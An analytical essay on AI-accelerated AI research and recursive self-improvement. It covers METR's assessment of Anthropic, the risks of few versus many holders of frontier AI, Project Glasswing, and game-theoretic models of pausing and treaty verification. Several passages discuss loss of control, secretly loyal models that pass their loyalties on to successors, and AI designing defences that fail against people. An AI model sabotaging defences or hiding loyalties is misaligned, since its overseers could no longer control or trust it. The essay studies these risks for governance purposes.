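Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no comparable break. METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers, a difference that a test of text prediction would miss. Until someone explains why the measures differ, the sevenfold change is a better measure of OpenAI's pretraining than of AI progress as a whole, and it is weak evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

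### What researchers expect

In a study published in 2026, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Berkeley and Stanford. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees generally expected AI to develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would happen next.

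The main division was between academics and people at the labs, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth. People at the labs see unreleased models and internal results, so they may know something that the academics don't. Their careers, and often the value of their shares, also depend on rapid progress, and they work with colleagues who expect it. The interviews can't separate these explanations, and 25 people are too few to represent the field. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured, so some participants may have changed their minds.

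Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems best at research for their own use. If those 17 are right, the gap between what the two groups can see will grow.

### Substantial help, but no closed loop

There is strong evidence that AI helps substantially with AI research. The measurements have different weaknesses. Lines of code exaggerate productivity, for example, but that can't explain why fewer of OpenAI's researchers have been coming to office hours for help. These results would be unlikely to occur together if AI contributed little. The size of the effect is much less certain, though a doubling of the pace at Anthropic is a reasonable central estimate.

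Nobody has shown that AI can improve itself without people. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

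Full RSI could still be close. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. This extrapolation assumes that AI will take over the tasks people still do as easily as it took over earlier ones, and the tests of judgement give some reason to doubt that assumption.

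### Why outsiders cannot check

Almost all of these figures come from the companies or from data they control. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

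Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This concern is reasonable, since a detailed explanation of why its research has accelerated might help rivals do the same. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to withhold those details, because they are valuable to its business.

A dispute about one number shows why independent access matters. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and that it privately considered it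 plausible that the speedup had already exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

Anthropic's public statement was defensible but gave readers little indication of how close the company was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra believes Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration as well.

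A company can have reasons to overstate or understate its figures. Investors like to hear that its research is speeding up, while a lower figure may let it avoid the stricter safeguards it has promised. These incentives can affect the figures without anyone lying, because someone has to choose which models to include, when to start counting, and how to round the result.

Evaluators who work inside a company are a partial answer, but they depend on the company for access. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Halfway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. During this period, a member of METR's team also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

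People outside the companies can still test released models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that the skills relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Such tests leave out the companies' internal models. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate of Anthropic's speedup rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once it included recent internal models.

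OpenAI wants the law to require frontier companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress toward RSI. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report, which would let elected officials examine the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

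## Whether few or many holders of the capability are more dangerous

Most of the researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed expect companies and governments to increasingly keep the best research AI for themselves. That prospect might reassure someone who worries about terrorists, but not someone who worries about the companies and governments. These two people disagree about how many independent holders of the capability there should be. A holder can direct frontier AI at any goal without asking permission. Anthropic is a holder, but its customers are not, because Anthropic can refuse their requests or close their accounts.

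### Three dangers

Misuse means a holder deliberately uses AI to cause great harm, for example by releasing an engineered virus. One malicious holder is enough to cause such harm, so the danger grows with the number of holders.

A holder could use AI to seize power over a country or the world. This is easiest when nobody else has comparable AI to resist with, so the danger shrinks as more holders have similarly capable AI.

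Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they can't stop it. This could happen to any holder, however well-meaning, so having more holders creates more chances of it. Competition may also make each of them less careful. But if a sole holder loses control, nobody else has a system of similar strength to contain the damage.

These dangers call for different safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that misuse may begin with a system that works as intended. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for aligning AI may also increase the risk of misuse by making it more useful to people with bad aims, and that how much this matters depends on who has access to the model.

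### The case against many holders

Suppose each of N holders has a probability p of causing a catastrophe over the next ten years, and that they act independently. The chance that one holder avoids it is 1 − p, and the chance that they all do is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Even if no single holder is especially dangerous and p is 0.5 percent, this comes to 1.5 percent for 3 holders, 39 percent for 100 and more than 99 percent for 1,000.

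The same formula applies when everyone means well. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can do something that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and acts if it seems so. The estimates contain random errors, so if the action is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone mistaken enough to go ahead.

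In one of their examples, the true value of the action is −1 and the errors in members' estimates have a standard deviation of 1. A single member has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. With four members, the chance that somebody acts is about 50 percent. Something like this happened in Australia, where many people could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin decided that a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

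Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people be more cautious about acting when more others could act. If actions are equally likely to be good or bad, and their values vary about as much as the errors in people's estimates, each person in a pair should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1. This helps only if the holders know roughly how many others there are and care about the common good.

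*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes a more favorable view of acting alone, and says people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. The mathematics partly supports this view, because a larger group is also more likely to include someone who will carry out a good idea that others wrongly reject. But when a good plan needs everyone's consent, a larger group is more likely to include someone who blocks it. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, and any leading lab could similarly spoil an agreement to slow down. More holders therefore make reckless action more likely and joint restraint harder.

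In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom takes the worry about many holders furthest. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that almost certainly devastates civilisation by default. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15 percent of the world's people dying or global output falling by more than half for over a decade. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from simple materials. Even if nearly everyone condemned its use, no government today could watch its citizens closely enough to stop every small group.

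Recursive self-improvement (RSI) would let people invent technologies faster, possibly including what Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks that stabilizing a world vulnerable to such a technology would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance. But a government that could watch everyone would also be very well placed to seize power. The argument also depends on whether a black ball exists and whether AI would help people invent one, and nobody knows either.

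### The case against few holders

A coup normally needs the help of many people, and soldiers or officials can refuse to take part. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing those people's work.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone at an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to them, and the army might later adopt those models without knowing about the loyalty. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. RSI makes secret loyalties more worrying, because a model that has one could pass it on when helping to train its successor.

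Anthropic describes a milder version of this concern. It thinks substantially automated research could let a 100-person company do the work of 10,000 or 100,000 people. A government or company with that much labour could watch a whole population or tailor its propaganda to each individual. People who seize power might also lose control of their AI, since plotters who can't trust other people would have few ways to check on it.

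Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing capabilities among several independent institutions, auditing models for secret loyalties, and making rules against using AI for coups. They do not conclude that everyone should have the strongest models. An army, a parliament and a few competing companies might be enough to restrain each other.

This protection fails if one holder gets too far ahead of the rest, which is why the effect of RSI on a small lead matters. The growth model with the exponent r gives some idea of the effect. Suppose two labs have the same number of chips, leave all their research to AI and learn nothing from each other. One lab's software is 10 percent better, and the other lab's first doubling takes six months. After 18 months, the model gives these results:

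| r | Improvement in the weaker lab's software | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times | 5 percent |
| 1 | 8 times | 10 percent |
| 1.2 | 11 times | 15 percent |
| 2 | 68 times | 163 percent |

Self-improvement alone turns a small lead into a very large one only if r is well above 1. Forethought put r between 0.5 and 2, so this could happen but is far from certain. A leader could also widen its lead in other ways, such as spending its profits on more chips or keeping its best model away from rivals. But rivals could copy its methods or hire its staff.

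### How many holders would be safest

An invented example combines these arguments. The chance that some holder causes a catastrophe, through misuse or loss of control, is 1 − (1 − p)^N, as before. The example adds a seizure risk of 20 percent divided by N, or 20 percent with one holder and 2 percent with ten. These numbers are not estimates of the real risk.

| Holders | Total risk if p = 0.5% | Total risk if p = 0.01% |
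|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| 45 | 20.6% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 39.6% | 1.2% |

The total is lowest when the number of holders is close to the square root of 0.2/p, which is about 6 if p is 0.5 percent and about 45 if p is 0.01 percent. Two people who agree on everything except p could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a world with 45 holders is safe. Nobody has come close to measuring p to within a factor of 50, so a government can't use this calculation to decide how many holders to allow.

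The best number of holders also depends on how the seizure risk falls as holders are added. If the leader is so far ahead that the others can't resist it, the risk stays at 20 percent however many there are. Each new holder then only adds danger, and the best number is one. If three equal holders are enough to deter one another completely, a fourth adds danger without adding protection. Both cases favour few holders, so someone who wants many has to believe that the benefits of competition continue well beyond the first few rivals.

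### Shared faults and unequal holders

The formula assumes that holders fail independently, but many of them may use the same model. Suppose 100 holders download one model, and there is a 0.5 percent chance that a hidden fault in it would cause a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 0.5 percent, not the 39 percent it would be if the risks were independent. But a catastrophe could strike all 100 holders at once, leaving none with a sound system to help the others. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated in this way when essential institutions depend on shared models.

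Holders also influence each other. If one lab skips a safety test to release its model sooner, its rivals may skip theirs, and p rises for everyone. Ten cautious holders could therefore be safer than three that are racing.

The assumption that every holder has the same p is even less realistic. Suppose 99 holders each have a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and one has a 5 percent chance. The total risk is 5.9 percent. Removing 50 of the careful holders lowers it only to 5.5 percent, while removing the dangerous one lowers it to 1 percent. If regulators can tell who is dangerous, they will reduce the risk much more by excluding that holder than by keeping the number of holders small.

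Crime gives some evidence that people differ this much. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks the risk into factors such as the number of attackers and how often each attacks. Some contributors thought the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang is not technical. LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Eight brokers account for 80 percent of the listings for access to hacked networks.

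Giving a million more people a capable model might therefore create far fewer than a million new attackers. But some contributors expected newcomers to work without a gang, and a person who wants to kill many people doesn't have to pay a deposit first.

### Building defences first

An attempt to cause a catastrophe can also fail. If p is 0.5 percent without defences, defences that stop 98 percent of attempts reduce it to 0.01 percent, which raises the best number of holders in the example from 6 to 45. Better defences can therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe, as people usually expect restricted access to do.

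Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has built a political programme around this idea. Buterin (2025) calls it "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" in *d/acc*. It means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin thinks spreading AI widely is not enough, because if attacking is easier than defending, the result may be a catastrophe, or someone may offer protection and then stay in charge permanently.

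He also thinks the authorities can be dangerous themselves. He points to the Covid pandemic, which may have come from research that several governments funded, and to the years the World Health Organization took to acknowledge that the disease was airborne.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor urge governments to make society more resilient to harm from AI instead of trying to limit who has it. They argue that limits would be hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that dependence on a few systems would create single points of failure. They would place many defences close to where an attack happens. A model writing a persuasive email often lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can check the sender and the links, whoever or whatever wrote the message.

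Both programmes need time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to adapt. Buterin says the most compelling objection he has heard is that AGI may be three years away and superintelligence another three, which is too soon to build everything he wants. In response, he would make people legally liable for harm, starting with those who use the AI. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. This puts him closer to Amodei than his talk of acceleration might suggest.

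Defence also works better against some dangers than others. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) responds to a scenario in which superhuman AI leads by 2030 to either utopia or total annihilation, and it relies largely on defensive technology to make annihilation less likely. Critics replied that AI would be designing the defences in such a world, and could design ones that didn't work if all the best systems were working together against people. This is a good objection where people have lost control of the strongest systems, but it is weak in cases of misuse, because the defenders' AI still works for them.

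### What happened in Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, is the largest test so far of using AI to defend software. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, instead of releasing it to the public, so they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. In June it invited about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

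Finding flaws turned out to be easy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, meaning those of high or critical severity, in the first month. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

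The gap then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's public record for open-source software:

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws Claude reported finding | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public in the record | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

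These figures make the repairs look somewhat worse than they were. Most of the flaws hadn't reached a maintainer by September, because people first had to check whether they were real. The record may also miss fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes in September, about twice the number in the record.

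The number of flaws is probably too high as well. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it. Garrity also found that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5 percent serious and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. False alarms don't help attackers much, but they use up the maintainers' time.

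Companies did better with their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and business customers used a less capable public Claude model to fix more than 2,100 in three weeks. These companies had paid staff and didn't need to persuade strangers to accept their changes. Having AI write more of the fixes would help, but The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) notes that two security companies found such fixes can introduce new flaws.

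VulnCheck counted 442 officially catalogued flaws that it could credit to Anthropic and found that attackers had so far exploited only two. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but one would also expect a low number if the project was working, because the maintainers had a head start and most of the flaws were still secret.

### Whether defenders with equal access can keep up

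The defenders in Project Glasswing had better access to Mythos Preview than attackers did, and repairs still fell behind. If everyone had received the model in April, attackers could have searched the same code on the same day. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, and users then have to install the update. An attacker who needed two days to turn the flaw into a working attack would have had at least 12 days to use it.

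Anthropic may have given defenders less of an advantage than it seems. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could already have found many of the same flaws with models they had. Secrecy about Mythos would then have protected little, and the maintainers' shortage of time would have been the main problem either way.

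In the long run, software may favour defenders. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and each one that developers fix is gone for every user who updates. Developers can also scan new code before they release it, which attackers can't do unless they steal it. The dangerous period comes first, while AI finds old flaws faster than people can repair them. Funding maintainers might shorten that period more than a better model would.

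Access can be partial during that time. In October Anthropic began offering vetted security teams three levels of access. On one test of 50 tasks, the safeguards for purely defensive users blocked 46, while those for teams that stage authorised attacks blocked none. Such a scheme lets many more people defend themselves, but Anthropic remains the only holder because it decides who qualifies.

Defense is harder in biology than in software because vaccines have to be manufactured and given to people, and access to the same AI doesn't give everyone the means to do that. Attackers also need materials and laboratory skill, so governments could restrict those instead of AI, for example by requiring companies that sell DNA to check their orders.

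Buterin's proposed defences avoid some of the delay because they work against new diseases. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which air filters have already reduced the spread, people carry devices that detect the virus in the air, and those who test positive stay at home. Suppose each patient would otherwise infect three others. If filters halved that to 1.5, the outbreak would shrink as long as the other measures prevented more than a third of the remaining infections. But people would have to install the filters before the outbreak, and AI models couldn't do that for them overnight.

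### What each side has to show

People who want few holders have to show that p stays high even with good defences, and that outsiders could stop the few from seizing power. The second claim gets less attention than it deserves. Embedded evaluators and audits for secret loyalties might help, but they offer little protection if the government that controls the strongest AI also chooses the auditors. The labs also have to protect their models from theft to keep the number of holders small.

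People who want many holders have to show that defences will be ready before the capability spreads. Project Glasswing is evidence against this for open-source software in 2026, and there is even less reason to assume it for biology. They also have to show that the extra holders would be strong enough to restrain the leader. A thousand small labs with last year's model might add considerable misuse risk but do almost nothing to prevent a coup.

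The safest number of holders can differ from one capability to another. Wide access to a model that is good at mathematics carries much less risk than wide access to one that can design viruses, so a lab could try to release the first and hold back the second. RSI makes that compromise less stable, because anyone with a model that can improve AI and enough compute to use it can try to build the abilities the lab left out.

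## Whether a slowdown could be enforced, and whom it would favour

The more labs there are near the frontier, the less any one of them can slow it down alone. Suppose the leading lab is three months ahead of its closest rival and pauses for a year. The frontier stays where it is for about three months, until the rival catches up and starts to advance it. Pausing for two years would not delay it any longer. This is roughly why Anthropic wanted a slowdown that other labs would join.

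The rival may need longer than three months, because it has been learning from the leader and now has less to copy. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for two countries. The follower's speed is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The second term represents ideas that spread from the leader, and it shrinks as the gap closes. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind therefore takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the model is not evidence that 12 months is right. He then calculated that the figures fit the model only if the follower gets 81 percent of its early progress from the leader. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and the top American labs are probably closer to that case.

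### Conitzer's game

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, reduces the race to a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each either starts RSI or waits. A player who starts it gains 1, but also causes expected damage r, which both players suffer equally. If the damage adds up, so that two RSI processes do twice as much harm as one, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

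| | B starts RSI | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A starts RSI | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| A waits | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Starting changes A's payoff by 1 − r whatever B does, so A should start if r is below 1 and wait if r is above 1. But the players are better off both starting than both waiting only if r is below ½.

When r is ¼, both players start RSI and each gains ½. When r is ¾, both still start, but each loses ½. If both had waited, neither would have lost anything. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. When r is 1½, RSI hurts even the player who starts it, so both should wait even without an agreement.

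Conitzer also tries the opposite assumption, that a second RSI process adds no risk, perhaps because RSI either always ends in disaster or never does. Each player then gets 1 − r if both start. With r at 1½, A should wait if B waits. But if B starts, A loses 1½ by waiting and only ½ by starting too. Both waiting and both starting are therefore stable outcomes, and the players need to coordinate on the better one. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt.

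Conitzer compares AI companies pursuing recursive self-improvement to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one is going to light them anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. He thinks habit could lead people into this absurd position after years of burning candles too small to do harm, and that AI companies may be pushing ahead now because they always have.

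In this game, the more dangerous both players believe RSI to be, the less they have to trust each other. Suppose A thinks there is a probability q that B will wait. On average A loses (1 − q)r by waiting and r − 1 by starting, so it should wait if q is greater than 1/r. A therefore has to be more than 67 percent sure that B will wait if r is 1½, but only more than 10 percent sure if r is 10.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two assumptions. If a second process did half as much extra damage as the first, the players would face a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between ⅔ and 1, and a Stag Hunt when r is between 1 and 2. Inspections may be enough to enforce an agreement in a Stag Hunt, because each side wants to wait once it knows the other is waiting. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agreement also needs penalties, because each side would still rather cheat.

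The game assumes that both players agree on r. A lab that puts r at ¼ will start whatever its rivals do, so inspecting those rivals won't stop it. Conitzer doesn't estimate r. He concludes that nobody understands the risks of RSI well enough to call it safe, and that people should be able to coordinate on waiting. He also admits that real labs have no single button to press, although governments could create a clear choice by setting a line that labs must not cross.

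### When to start, when to stop and who decides

Such a limit needs a trigger, which could be a level of capability. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. A capability trigger takes effect when the danger arrives, but someone has to measure the capability. Outsiders may not know how close a lab is to the threshold, as happened with Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration.

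It is even harder to say when a slowdown should end. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI. One person refused to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing weaknesses in software, through deeply understanding how to align advanced AI, to making sure AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

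Conitzer thinks the group disagreed because its members were imagining different outcomes. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, which would mostly act through computers. Others imagined AI that ran factories and robots, or AI whose thinking people could not follow at all. Secure software would help a good deal if AI mostly acted through computers, but hardly at all if people could not follow its thinking. A fixed date like 2040 avoids the argument, but it may arrive before anyone has made AI safe.

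Someone also has to judge whether labs have met the conditions. Amodei would give much of this work to embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body to test new models before broad release, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Such tests would not cover a lab's internal use of the model.

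Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. The law requires banks to accept the supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent, and banks that defy them risk heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work to apply for one eventually. The offer that a member of METR's team turned down shows that this worry is realistic. Public funding and a legal right of access would answer much of the objection, and Amodei's November proposals would at least make access compulsory.

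Even an independent judge might not be able to follow the evidence. Conitzer gives the example of a court deciding whether to grant bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar question, people may find it very hard to reject a superhuman AI's argument that its successor is safe.

### Finding hidden training and hidden research

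Rivals have agreed to limits and verified compliance before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Gan notes that cooperation is easier when few players share a large stake, as they would in a pause between the two leading AI powers.

Inspectors could look for hidden training much as they look for weapons. Under Plan A, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited clusters. Someone might still hide a small cluster, but probably not one big enough for a frontier training run.

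Hidden AI research is harder to find than missile silos. Satellites can count silos, which have only one purpose, but a lab uses the same chips to serve customers, do safety research and make its models more capable. It could declare every chip honestly and still run its newest model as an automated researcher on machines that it says are answering customers' questions. To catch this, inspectors would need records of what the models were doing and a way to tell safety research from capabilities research.

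Companies and governments have good reasons to keep such records secret. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report show that companies worry similarly about their competitors. A Chinese inspector would presumably see less than METR did, unless someone found a way to check a lab's activity without revealing its methods.

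*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 from employees of AI companies, asks for help in developing the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but does not ask any lab to slow down yet. It warns that AI could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The first 1,134 signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI unit and the start-up Thinking Machines.

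The signatories believe that the tools for a slowdown do not exist. Later recommendations from IFP, a Washington think tank, suggest that these tools were still at an early stage. IFP wants the United States to use its talks with China to "prepare verification measures", and wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together. Evaluators embedded in AI companies are already at work, but only with the companies' consent. It is easier to imagine hostile governments agreeing to count each other's chips, but neither method is enough by itself to detect hidden research.

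### How long an agreement could last

Inspectors have to find cheating soon enough for the other side to respond. Suppose they have a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project. If the project takes 12 months to gain a decisive lead, they have about a 72 percent chance of discovering it in time (1 − 0.9¹²). If it takes six months, the chance falls to 47 percent, and they would need a 19 percent chance each month to get back to 72 percent.

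Gan argues that this window shrinks during the pause. Labs stop improving their models but keep installing chips, so a country that cheats in the second year can work faster than one that cheats in the first. In his example, compute doubles every six months, and the time a follower would need to catch up with the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years.

A shorter window calls for more monitoring, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause. Gan calculates how long the agreement remains worthwhile for both:

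| Conditions | Months for which both countries can support the pause |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 0 |

Plan A's pause would last 60 months. These figures depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, so they do not predict when a real agreement would fail. They do show that a treaty that limits training but lets data centres keep growing becomes harder to enforce every month. Enforcement would weaken more slowly if the treaty also limited new chips. Racing also remains a stable outcome in Gan's game, as it does in Conitzer's Stag Hunt, so a workable treaty would not be enough to get either country to sign.

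### The American lead over China

According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the best Chinese models trail American ones by "several months or more". Gan's inputs of a six-month American lead and 12 months for China to catch up if America stopped are consistent with that estimate. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that compute was likely to decide the competition. He said that China's best chips were much less capable than America's and falling further behind, partly because of export controls.

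The case against slowing down is that it would use up this lead. The AI Futures Project's estimates suggest that Amodei's proposed waiting period alone could use up most of a six-month lead, and he wants an extra year or two. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing could provide that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If the lead is 6 to 12 months, he can be right only if China also slows down or falls further behind for another reason.

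People who favour slowing down reply that a lead is most useful when the time goes to safety work. If an American lab builds a system it cannot control, a six-month lead over a Chinese lab helps no one. Only a country with a lead can take time to test and repair its models and still finish first.

Gan's model supports part of this reply, since a follower that relies on the leader's ideas slows down when the leader does. But he finds that some domestic rules could make the world less safe if China kept racing. A monthly limit on risk, or a required delay before labs may use new models for research, lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe. But both rules cause most of their delay late in the process, when models are already very capable. The follower can then catch up at the most dangerous stage, which raises the global risk.

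The lag resembles Amodei's waiting period, so the result is a serious warning for his plan. But it assumes a 75 percent chance that development at full speed ends in catastrophe, and other assumptions might give a different result. Gan finds that slowing the follower's own research, or the spread of ideas to it, gives the leader more time. Export controls and better security could do that, so there is good reason to combine them with pacing.

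They could also make an agreement harder to reach. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Beijing denounced Amodei's September essay as fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook". A government that sees American restraint as a way to preserve American dominance has little reason to show the same restraint.

The two governments have nevertheless taken a small step. In November Amodei praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, one outcome of a state visit in September, and for encouraging further cooperation. A hotline could help the two countries avoid mistaking an accident for an attack and give officials some practice in sharing information, but it wouldn't limit what either country trains. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed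 to limit strategic weapons.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise any that get in its way. In Karpf's view, Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf would rather regulators enforced the law more aggressively and held companies liable for harm. Amodei's November proposals also keep companies liable, so the two men now disagree less about liability than about who should write the rules.

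The timing of Anthropic's share sale has added to the suspicion. Amodei published his essay in mid-September, while the company was preparing to go public, and its prospectus leaked about two weeks later. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf thinks Amodei's commercial ambitions outweigh his concern, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

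The timing is weak evidence about motives. Companies have to warn investors about serious risks, and most investors would not welcome a promise to grow more slowly unless they expected competitors to slow down too. Anthropic also announced the delay to its next model after its shares started trading, when bad news could cost its new shareholders money.

Goertzel, who has long worked on artificial general intelligence, thinks whether the labs are sincere is the wrong question. He finds much of what they say about risk reasonable, but sees sincere worry "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest" and elitism. He argues that people explain their actions with stories that protect their self-image, so a chief executive can honestly believe that what is good for the company is good for humanity. He applies this to himself too, and concludes that nobody should rely on getting AI into the right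 hands. That is a good argument against letting Anthropic design the rules alone, but it does not show whether AI is moving too fast.

Whom a slowdown favours depends heavily on its design. If every lab had to stop training, the leader would keep the best product on the market and save the cost of developing the next one. If labs could train models up to a ceiling, its rivals could catch up. A waiting period would also hold the leader back, because it could not use its newest model to develop a successor while rivals closed the gap. Amodei's rules would exempt small companies until they approached the frontier, when they would have to pay for evaluators and risk assessments that a large company can afford more easily. The charge of protecting incumbents is therefore strongest against a complete freeze and weakest against a ceiling that applies equally to everyone.

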